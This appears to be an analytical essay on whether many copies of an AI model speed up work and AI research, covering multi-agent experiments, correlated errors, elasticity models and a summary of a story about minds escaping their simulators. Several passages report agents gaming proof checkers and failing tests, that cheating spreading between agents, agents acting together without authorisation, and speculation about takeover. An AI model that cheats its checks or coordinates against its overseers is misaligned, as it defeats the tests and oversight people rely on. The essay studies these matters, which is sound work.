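If 5% of the job is serial, a thousand copies finish it

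1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95/1,000) ≈ 19.6

times as fast as one copy. No number of copies can make it more than 20 times as fast, because the serial 5% takes as long as it did before. The first ten copies already give a speed-up of 6.9, and the next 990 don't quite triple it.

The speedup depends heavily on the serial share. The same thousand copies would be about 167 times as fast as one with a share of 0.5%, but just under twice as fast with a share of 50%. Someone picturing a thousand busy engineers is unlikely to notice whether the serial share is 0.5% or 5%, yet the speedup is more than eight times as large at 0.5%.

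The law is less restrictive than it first appears. If each copy thinks ten times as fast as a person, the serial thinking takes a tenth of the time, although a machine part takes just as long to arrive. And the law only limits how much sooner copies can finish a single job. A thousand copies answering different customers' questions don't have to wait for one another, so they can serve a thousand times as many customers as one copy.

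### Experiments with teams

Amdahl's law applies if dividing a job takes no effort, but agents have to spend some of their effort coordinating. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured the effect in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, the agents reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. Each team was allowed the same total amount of computation as the single agent.

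| Task | Single agent's score | Change with a team, from worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. In financial analysis, the best team scored 63%, compared with 35% for the single agent. The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%.

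The agents' logs show why the two extremes occurred. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. Each Minecraft task was a chain of short steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Their messages used up computation that a single agent would have used for the task itself.

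The smaller differences may be due to chance, since the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent alone succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because that left less room for improvement. They consider this their best-supported result.

An equal budget is the right condition for a company deciding how to use hardware it already has, but it is a harsh test of the copies argument, in which every extra copy comes with its own hardware. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to the argument's conditions, because the costs of the systems it tested grew roughly in line with their size. It compared four designs, from one agent to seven, on command-line tasks. Larger designs improved accuracy only if the underlying model was good enough, and accuracy peaked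 at an intermediate design, so adding agents didn't always help, even when they came with extra computation.

The communication a team needs can also grow faster than the team. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took about seven turns (rounds of reasoning and response) to finish a task. A curve fitted to small teams predicts 157 turns for ten agents, or about 16 each. The curve is unreliable far beyond the data, where it predicts some 400,000 turns for a thousand agents, or 400 each. No company of a thousand people has everyone talk to everyone else. If each manager directs ten others, a thousand workers need only 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 managers. The main concern is then how much information gets lost on its way up and down, and we can't learn much about that from experiments with fewer than ten agents.

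### One model in several roles

Most of these teams were copies of one model with different instructions, so the experiments also give some evidence on whether asking one model to play several experts helps. Assigning roles improved results in the financial tasks, where each role led a copy to different documents, but worsened them in Minecraft, where the roles gave the copies nothing new to find out. This fits the earlier point that a model playing a virologist can't report an experiment it has no information about.

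Having the experts argue with one another doesn't reliably improve results either. Kim and colleagues cite work by Smit and others in which debates between agents didn't consistently beat asking one model the same question several times and taking its most common answer. None of these findings isolates the effect of the role itself. To do that, an experimenter would have to compare a "virologist", an "economist" and a "lawyer" with three copies that received the same documents but no job titles.

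### Pooling opinions

Copies can also work on the same question and pool their answers, as a jury or a panel of forecasters does. This helps most when their errors are independent. The statistician Leslie Kish worked out a correction for surveys that question several people in one household, since relatives tend to give similar answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply it to repeated answers from an AI model. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, then n answers are worth

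n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand copies are worth 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about ten. However many copies there are, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ.

This formula measures how much information pooled judgments contain, so it doesn't apply to divided labour. A thousand copies that each translate a different page will translate a thousand pages, even if they make similar errors, such as mistranslating the same word.

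Measured correlations are usually much higher than 0.1. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each answer ten times. The correlation between repeated ratings by the same model ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel whose members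 erred independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

Some of those 51 may not be real mistakes. Many of the sentences were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about them, and the models may have shared a reasonable minority reading. That explanation is less plausible for multiple-choice questions about law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3%. The best model alone scored 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

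Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes as one another. But they also make fewer mistakes, so their shared errors might still do less harm.

People's errors are correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three AI models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Putting these figures into Kish's formula shows how many independent opinions a thousand correlated ones would equal at each level of correlation.

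| Source of the opinions | Error correlation | Worth of a thousand opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated ratings by one model | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| AI forecasters | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Kohli's nine judges, across three sets of questions | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.6 to 3.0 |
| Human forecasters | 0.1 to 0.3 | 3.3 to 9.9 |

A thousand human forecasters are therefore worth no more than about ten independent ones, and possibly only three. The copies argument compares AIs with people, so the fair comparison is 1.3 for a thousand AI forecasters against 3 to 10 for a thousand human ones. The AIs are at a real disadvantage, but a far smaller one than if the thousand people counted as a thousand independent forecasters. A government that consulted a thousand copies about a war would get roughly one opinion, which is dangerous if the copies' agreement makes the government more confident.

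### When a checker can pick out the right answer

Adding copies helps far more when there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers the rest of the time. Ten attempts have a 97% chance of including the right answer. But if nobody can tell which answer is right and a thousand copies vote, the popular wrong answer will almost certainly win. Bay and Yearick conclude that the main limit is recognising a right answer, because more attempts keep producing correct answers long after the accuracy of voting has stopped improving.

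Software tests and programs that check mathematical proofs can do this job. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one of a thousand succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%.

The calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model. If the model can't solve half of the problems, even a million attempts at each will solve only the other half. Still, many unreliable copies with a good checker may do something that none of them could do reliably alone.

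Most professional work has no such checker. Mercor (2026) tests agents on such work with its APEX-Agents benchmark, and therefore distinguishes between tasks that a model completes at least once in four runs and those it completes every time. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 56.3% of tasks in all four runs. If a model completes a task only sometimes, an employer would have to check each result or risk using a bad one.

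More attempts also make it more likely that some copy will find a flaw in the checker. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of finding one, the chance that at least one of a thousand does is about 63%. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case, in which a hundred Google DeepMind agents worked on mathematics problems and shared a library of accepted proofs. One agent discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The checker accepted the result, and the platform added it to the library, where other agents found it while looking for good techniques.

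The agents had solved 37 problems honestly before this, according to tbreak, a technology site. They then "solved" the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the false proofs, warning the others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating. Anyone counting accepted proofs would have seen a huge gain in productivity.

### Behaviour that spreads

It is hard to tell why the cheating spread in the DeepMind project because many things happened at once. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied the question in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test. They could comply by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting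 the fault.

When agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of everyone's code, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also broke it, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking cheats as rejected reduced the cheating but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record (34%) still cheated.

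Vaid thinks the agents treated acceptance as permission. Results from agents who worked alone support this. When they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 when they weren't told this. But the record also showed the agents a method that worked, which may be why many copied even the rejected cheats.

In larger networks, each of 256 agents could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always spread.

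Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models cheat least may depend on the setting. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them the experimenters planted the first cheat.

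The main lesson for the copies argument is that tests of one copy may not predict how a group of copies will behave. The same model, given the same rule against cheating, was mostly honest when it worked alone but mostly dishonest when it worked with others. The evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real incident in which hundreds of agents acted together without authorisation. This makes it more credible that copies might coordinate against people's wishes, as Karnofsky assumes. But agents can copy a cheat from one another without sharing a long-term goal, and a takeover would require them to keep cooperating after the test was over.

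### Advantages that people lack

The similarity that makes copies repeat one another's mistakes could also help them work together. If one copy works out how to use an unfamiliar program, it can write instructions that every other copy can read within seconds, whereas a company has to train its employees one by one. Copies may also be more likely than people to understand a note as its writer meant it. They have no careers to protect, so they have less reason to hoard information or take credit for another copy's work.

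The experiments on cheating offer some indirect support for this. In one, a single accepted example raised the share of agents who cheated from 9% to 86% for one model and from 17% to 58% for another. A good technique might spread just as quickly. But written notes don't pass on everything. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on a new one 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not far above the 32% for agents who started with an empty record. A useful skill might also be lost in such a handover.

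Better communication could change these results. Today's agents mostly have to share their thoughts in words, which takes time and computation. Kim and colleagues suggest that future agents might share their internal states directly, and that this could change how the time and computation needed grow with team size. Developers could also reduce shared errors by having copies work separately before seeing one another's answers, though the copies would still share errors from training.

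So far, researchers have tested the premise only at a small scale. Kim and colleagues measured the performance of teams of up to nine agents. Vaid studied networks of 256 agents, but measured how many cheated, not how much useful work they did. Neither study compared the agents with human teams, which also waste time in meetings and repeat one another's mistakes. A thousand copies could plausibly do better than a thousand equally skilled people at answering customers' questions but worse at forecasting a war.

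## How much faster would AI research go with an army of automated researchers?

Copies of an AI model would speed up AI progress most if they did AI research, because that work produces better AI. But researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If an army of automated researchers had to share the chips of a company with a few thousand staff, they might spend much of their time waiting for results.

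Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to estimate the speed-up with an imagined case. They call it an intuition pump and, unlike most people who use one, they list the details that could be changed and vary several of them.

### Three companies

The case compares three companies that each use 10 million H100-years of computing in total, but with different amounts of labour. (An H100-year is what one Nvidia H100 chip can do in a year.)

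| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Mostly typical tech employees, some of the field's best | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

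NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp is NormalCorp with a smaller staff that works at one-fiftieth the speed and includes nobody outstanding.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least about 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times.

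A sceptic who thinks faster researchers would be useless without more chips then has to explain why slower researchers with the same chips would do so badly. Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that the argument can also work in reverse. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little from AutomatedCorp.

The inference from SlowCorp to automated researchers depends on the premise that extra labour helps about as much as missing labour hurts. Nothing in the description of SlowCorp shows this, even if one imagines the company doing very badly.

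### Making the two steps comparable

AutomatedCorp has fifty times NormalCorp's staff, but NormalCorp has only five times SlowCorp's. Greenblatt and Lifland chose unequal steps to allow for crowding. As a company grows, its employees duplicate more of one another's work and spend more time coordinating, so useful work grows more slowly than headcount. Economists often express this by raising headcount to a power below 1. With a crowding exponent of 0.5, for example, four times as many people do twice as much. The chosen numbers amount to an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 staff, and a much harsher 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000:

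5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2.

The extra 196,000 researchers therefore only about triple the useful labour. Most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed, so anyone who pictures a vast army is focusing on the less important factor. Together, number and speed give AutomatedCorp about 160 times as much labour as NormalCorp, before counting quality. With 20,000 researchers instead of 200,000, it would still have about 80 times as much.

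An exponent may still overstate progress when the number of researchers is very large. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that with a fixed exponent, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Trammell concludes that at any given time there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work can raise that limit, but somebody has to develop them.

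Speed has a similar limit. A training run that takes a week would last almost a year for an AutomatedCorp researcher. This is easy to miss in the story because the company gets 50 years and could apparently spend five of them on one training job. Greenblatt and Lifland notice this and tell readers to ignore that advantage.

They discuss several other ways in which the two steps might differ:

- **Short deadlines.** People need time to get started, so a year may be worth more than 50 times as much as a week. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total computing if this seems unfair. They add that 50 uninterrupted years might also be worth more than 50 times one year, though they expect the effect to be larger at SlowCorp's end.
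- **The best people.** SlowCorp loses its stars, while AutomatedCorp gains thousands more. If progress depends on a few outstanding people, losing them hurts more than the extra ones help. A fairer version would make everyone at SlowCorp worse and everyone at AutomatedCorp better by the same amount, but readers would then have to imagine superhuman researchers.
- **Diversity.** Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the AI researchers won't all miss the same good ideas. Given how often today's models make the same mistakes, that is a substantial assumption.

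These adjustments all concern the amount of useful labour. The larger uncertainty is how much extra labour can achieve with the same amount of computing.

### How easily labour can replace computing

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm that has one driver for every car gains almost nothing by hiring more drivers, because the elasticity between drivers and cars is close to zero. The elasticity between gas and oil is very high for a power station that can burn either, since it can switch to whichever is cheaper.

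In AI research, extra labor can replace some computing but not all of it. Researchers with more time can plan their experiments better, run smaller ones and stop failing runs early. But at some point they have to train a model to see whether an idea works.

Economists often use a formula in which the elasticity stays constant. Set NormalCorp's labour, computing and pace of progress all to 1, and give labour and computing equal weight. Then

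pace = (0.5 × labour^ρ + 0.5 × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). When the elasticity is 1, this becomes the square root of labour times computing. Fifty times as much labour then makes progress √50, or about 7, times as fast, and a fiftieth as much makes it about 7 times slower. The two steps are symmetrical, as the story of the three companies requires.

When the elasticity is 0.5, the formula becomes

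pace = 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/computing).

With a fiftieth of the labour, the speed of research relative to today is now 2 ÷ (50 + 1), or about 25 times slower, while fifty times the labour gives 2 ÷ (0.02 + 1), or only about twice as fast.

| Elasticity | With a fiftieth of the labour | With fifty times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 times slower | No faster | No faster |
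| 0.5 | 25 times slower | 2 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 0.71 | 14 times slower | 3.5 times as fast | 6 times as fast |
| 0.83 | 10 times slower | 5 times as fast | 32 times as fast |
| 1 | 7 times slower | 7 times as fast | No limit |
| 2.58 | 2.7 times slower | 19 times as fast | No limit |

With equal weights, the slowdown and the speed-up in each row multiply to 50, apart from rounding. So the worse one expects SlowCorp to do, the less one should expect AutomatedCorp to gain, which is the opposite of what the story suggests.

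The story works better if labour has more weight than computing. With an elasticity of 1 and a weight of 0.8 on labour, multiplying or dividing labour by 50 speeds up or slows down research by a factor of 23. A reader could therefore expect SlowCorp to be crippled either because labour is very important, which implies a large speed-up, or because labour and computing are hard to substitute for each other, which implies a small one. Imagining SlowCorp doesn't show which explanation is right.

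Greenblatt and Lifland's estimates fit an elasticity of 1 quite well. With equal weights, 160 times as much labour makes progress about 13 times as fast. A 20-fold speed-up would need 400 times as much labour, so AutomatedCorp's better researchers would have to make up the remaining factor of 2.5. At an elasticity of 0.5, AutomatedCorp can't double NormalCorp's pace, no matter how many researchers it has or how good they are.

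### Companies that have adapted to their inputs

Greenblatt and Lifland raise a version of this objection themselves, using the example of a wheat farm. The farm would produce far less wheat with a hundredth of its water, but hardly any more with a hundred times as much. Similarly, a company that has balanced its spending on salaries and chips might waste most of one input if it moved far from that balance in either direction.

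They doubt that this matters much, for two reasons. First, the computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, so they don't believe that research works only within a narrow range of inputs. Second, companies can't hire employees who think 50 times as fast, so a balanced budget shows the value of a few more ordinary employees but not the value of much faster ones.

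The point about salaries is good. The history of computing is weaker evidence, because that growth took over a decade and companies changed their methods along the way. If SlowCorp suddenly had 625,000 chips per researcher and today's methods, it would probably struggle. If it had always had that many chips per researcher, it might have automated most of its experiments and learned to finish large training runs in a day. This second SlowCorp is the fair comparison, but it's so unfamiliar that most people will have no clear intuition about it.

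AutomatedCorp would also have to adapt. It might gain little at first from suddenly having many more researchers, then much more once it had found ways to use them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the economist Chad Jones's idea that inputs are often hard to substitute for one another in the short run but easier in the long run, because people invent new methods of production. It suggests that for AIs that think very fast, the long run might arrive within days or weeks.

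### The slow aliens

Greenblatt and Lifland defend the symmetry of the two steps with another story, about aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones, but who have about as much computing power as we do. In the aliens' version of the three-company story, the normal company would be our SlowCorp, and the automated company would be roughly our NormalCorp. If the aliens concluded that automation would hardly help because they were already making nearly full use of their chips, they would be wrong, and we might be making the same mistake.

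This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that returns to labour happen to run out at the human level. But the argument for symmetry works only if we have no idea whether our position is like the aliens', and we can find out something about that. At an elasticity of 0.5, 1% more labour would speed up the aliens' research by almost 1%, while 1% more computing would speed it up by about 0.02%. NormalCorp, with its equal weights, would gain 0.5% from either. A company can measure these effects by making small changes to its teams and budgets. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by making an exception for experiments that vary the amount of labour.

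### Chips or experiments?

Epoch AI argued for a lower elasticity by analogy with manufacturing, where one estimate puts the elasticity between labour and capital (machines and buildings) at 0.7. Forethought calculates that this value would limit AI research to about six times its current speed, even with unlimited AI researchers. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy imply limits from about 2 to 100 times the current speed.

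Forethought gives several reasons to distrust the analogy. Those estimates often come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automation could raise it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The sample is small, but hiring more factory staff has no similar effect.

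Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many tests of models at a given level of ability. Researchers can therefore run more experiments even without more chips.

A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs, really matter, because some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Better algorithms don't help, because companies use them to make their largest models more capable, and the most important experiments become more demanding too. If a company's biggest training run uses a third of its chips for a year, it can run only three such experiments a year, whether people or AIs design them.

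Forethought replies that researchers may be able to predict large-scale results from smaller and smaller experiments. It also notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen sharply. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Forethought sees no slowdown. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the objection. But it doesn't show that algorithms can keep improving at this rate indefinitely, because the smallest experiment that still predicts a huge model's behaviour may be growing too.

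Forethought's own range for the elasticity is about 0.83 to 1, which puts the limit on speed at 32 times or more. One of its main reasons is that limits below 10 seem implausible to its author, who talked to people in the field and thought through what unlimited researchers could do, such as designing far better experiments and optimising every piece of software. This is another intuition pump, in which trillions of superintelligent researchers arrive at today's laboratories, and it is no easier to judge than AutomatedCorp. Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic can simply accept a low limit.

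### An estimate from AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper over those years while wages rose, so if labour and computing are good substitutes, the companies should have shifted strongly towards computing. When wages double relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimising company will double its computing per employee if the elasticity is 1 and won't change it if the elasticity is zero.

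The companies did shift strongly, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw computing. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages because training runs grew so large. The new estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, an elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

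In the earlier table, the first result corresponds to a 19-fold speed-up from fifty times the labour, and the second to no speed-up. The data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess several of the inputs. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant over the whole period, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

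The elasticity also affects whether a speed-up can feed on itself, with better algorithms allowing more AI researchers to run, who then find still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, progress can explode only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only that the gains from extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

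Even then, Trammell adds, an explosion may come later or not at all if tools for dividing research improve more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows. A big one-time speed-up could still matter a great deal. Greenblatt and Lifland think that if AutomatedCorp really made algorithms improve more than 20 times as fast, it would be hard for diminishing returns to keep AI from making at least three years' worth of progress in one year.

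### Speed-ups in 2026

Companies have now automated enough of their research for outsiders to look for a speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing staff.

METR used an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on tasks with checkable answers. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged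 that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It very tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's statements are also hard to interpret. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

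Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. A model's capabilities depend on algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to become perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. She then assumes an elasticity of 1 with equal weights, so the labour needed is the square of that speedup, or four to nine times as much. She raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She pictures each researcher living in a time warp and getting ten days of work done every day. Like AutomatedCorp, this scenario is about speed, and she warns readers not to picture each researcher as a team of ten.

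Cotra notes that staff at Anthropic informally estimated about 12 times, but this is weak support. METR gave those answers little weight because the staff hadn't thought about them for long, and it had already warned in a May review that answers to such surveys are badly calibrated. Counts of output have similar problems. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

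If Cotra is right that AI is making algorithms improve two to three times as fast, an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights is too low, because even unlimited labour could then at most double the pace. An elasticity of 0.71 would still be possible, but AI would have to provide 5 to 22 times as much labour instead of 4 to 9. So a real doubling would be evidence against the most pessimistic estimates, but it wouldn't confirm the optimistic ones.

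Faster progress could have other explanations. Epoch AI finds that since reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering) appeared in September 2024, the best released models have improved in a straight line, at 14 points a year on its index compared with 6 for other models. That looks like the effect of one new technique rather than a strengthening feedback loop, though the trend could miss a later acceleration in unreleased models. Before METR's assessment, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals or have made an unusually large training run. METR rejected faster growth in training computing as the explanation, but accepted that Anthropic's slow start could have inflated the estimate. The estimate drops to 1.4 when other companies are included, which fits that possibility.

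OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Experiments per researcher had also reached a record, though the company's computing power had grown too. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these numbers, because the tasks hardest to automate become bottlenecks and computing power may matter more over time.

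A November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, shows how uneven the automation is. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

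We can't infer the elasticity from any of this. If a day of agent time is worth a day of a researcher's, which is a generous assumption, OpenAI had 4.1 times as much research labour as its staff alone could provide. With equal weights on labour and computing, and the same amount of computing, progress would be 2.0 times as fast at an elasticity of 1 and 1.6 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

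Past forecasts are a little more informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt, the AutomatedCorp story's main author, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR is right, he was too cautious about the near term. This is some evidence that he isn't inclined to exaggerate, but today's agents are far from AutomatedCorp's staff, so it can't confirm a 20-fold speed-up.

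### Experiments that would settle the question

The possible elasticities will become easier to tell apart if AI labour keeps growing faster than computing. Suppose labour rises from 10 times its original level to 100 times while the computing available for experiments stays the same. Progress would speed up by a further factor of 3.2 at an elasticity of 1, 2.2 at 0.83, 1.6 at 0.71 and 1.1 at 0.5. But by the time a company could see which elasticity was right, it might have little time to react.

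Researchers could get answers much sooner by running an experiment. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. That would show how quickly crowding sets in. To estimate the elasticity as well, the experimenters would need to vary the supply of chips. If labour and computing have equal weight, multiplying either one alone by ten should make progress 3.2 times as fast at an elasticity of 1, but only 1.8 times as fast at 0.5. The experimenters could also vary the agents' speed separately from their number, since the case for AutomatedCorp depends mostly on speed.

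A company could test SlowCorp with people by giving one team a week and 50 times its usual number of chips, while another team worked on the same problem for a year with the usual number. The result would be hard to interpret alone, because we would expect the one-week team to do poorly either if labour is very important or if it is hard to replace. Together with the experiment on agents, it would help separate these two possibilities.

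Small models can't settle the dispute about near-frontier experiments, because the sceptic claims that results from small models stop predicting results from large ones. The leading companies probably have the relevant evidence already. Whenever they test an idea at several model sizes, they learn how often an improvement carries over to a larger model and how small a test they can trust. An auditor with METR's access could publish these figures without describing the ideas. If tests using a thousandth of a company's chips predict large-scale results as well as they did five years ago, the case for a tight bottleneck is weak. But AutomatedCorp's researchers will spend most of their fifty years waiting for experiments if the smallest reliable test keeps growing along with the largest models.

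## How much could a superintelligence infer from very little data?

AutomatedCorp's researchers would spend less time waiting if they learned more from each experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* suggests that a superintelligence could learn far more from each observation than people do. It is the source of the claim that such a mind would think of Einstein's theory of gravity after seeing a few pictures of a falling apple.

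### The alien message

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 on our scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one every second as seen from Earth. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so each change encodes one bit. The changes stop after about seven weeks, or 4,194,304 bits.

Researchers find that the bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell, and that neighbouring cells tend to be alike. After years of work, two theories survive. The grid is either a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to simple rules. A new grid arrives every ten years. The second fits the five-dimensional theory, the third shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as physicists expect.

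The grids turn out to be frames of a video. The senders, who seem to be running our universe as a simulation, are much slower and less intelligent than people. Humans eventually persuade the senders to provide Internet access, then read their physics papers and trick one of them into mixing some vials that produce tiny machines. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans.

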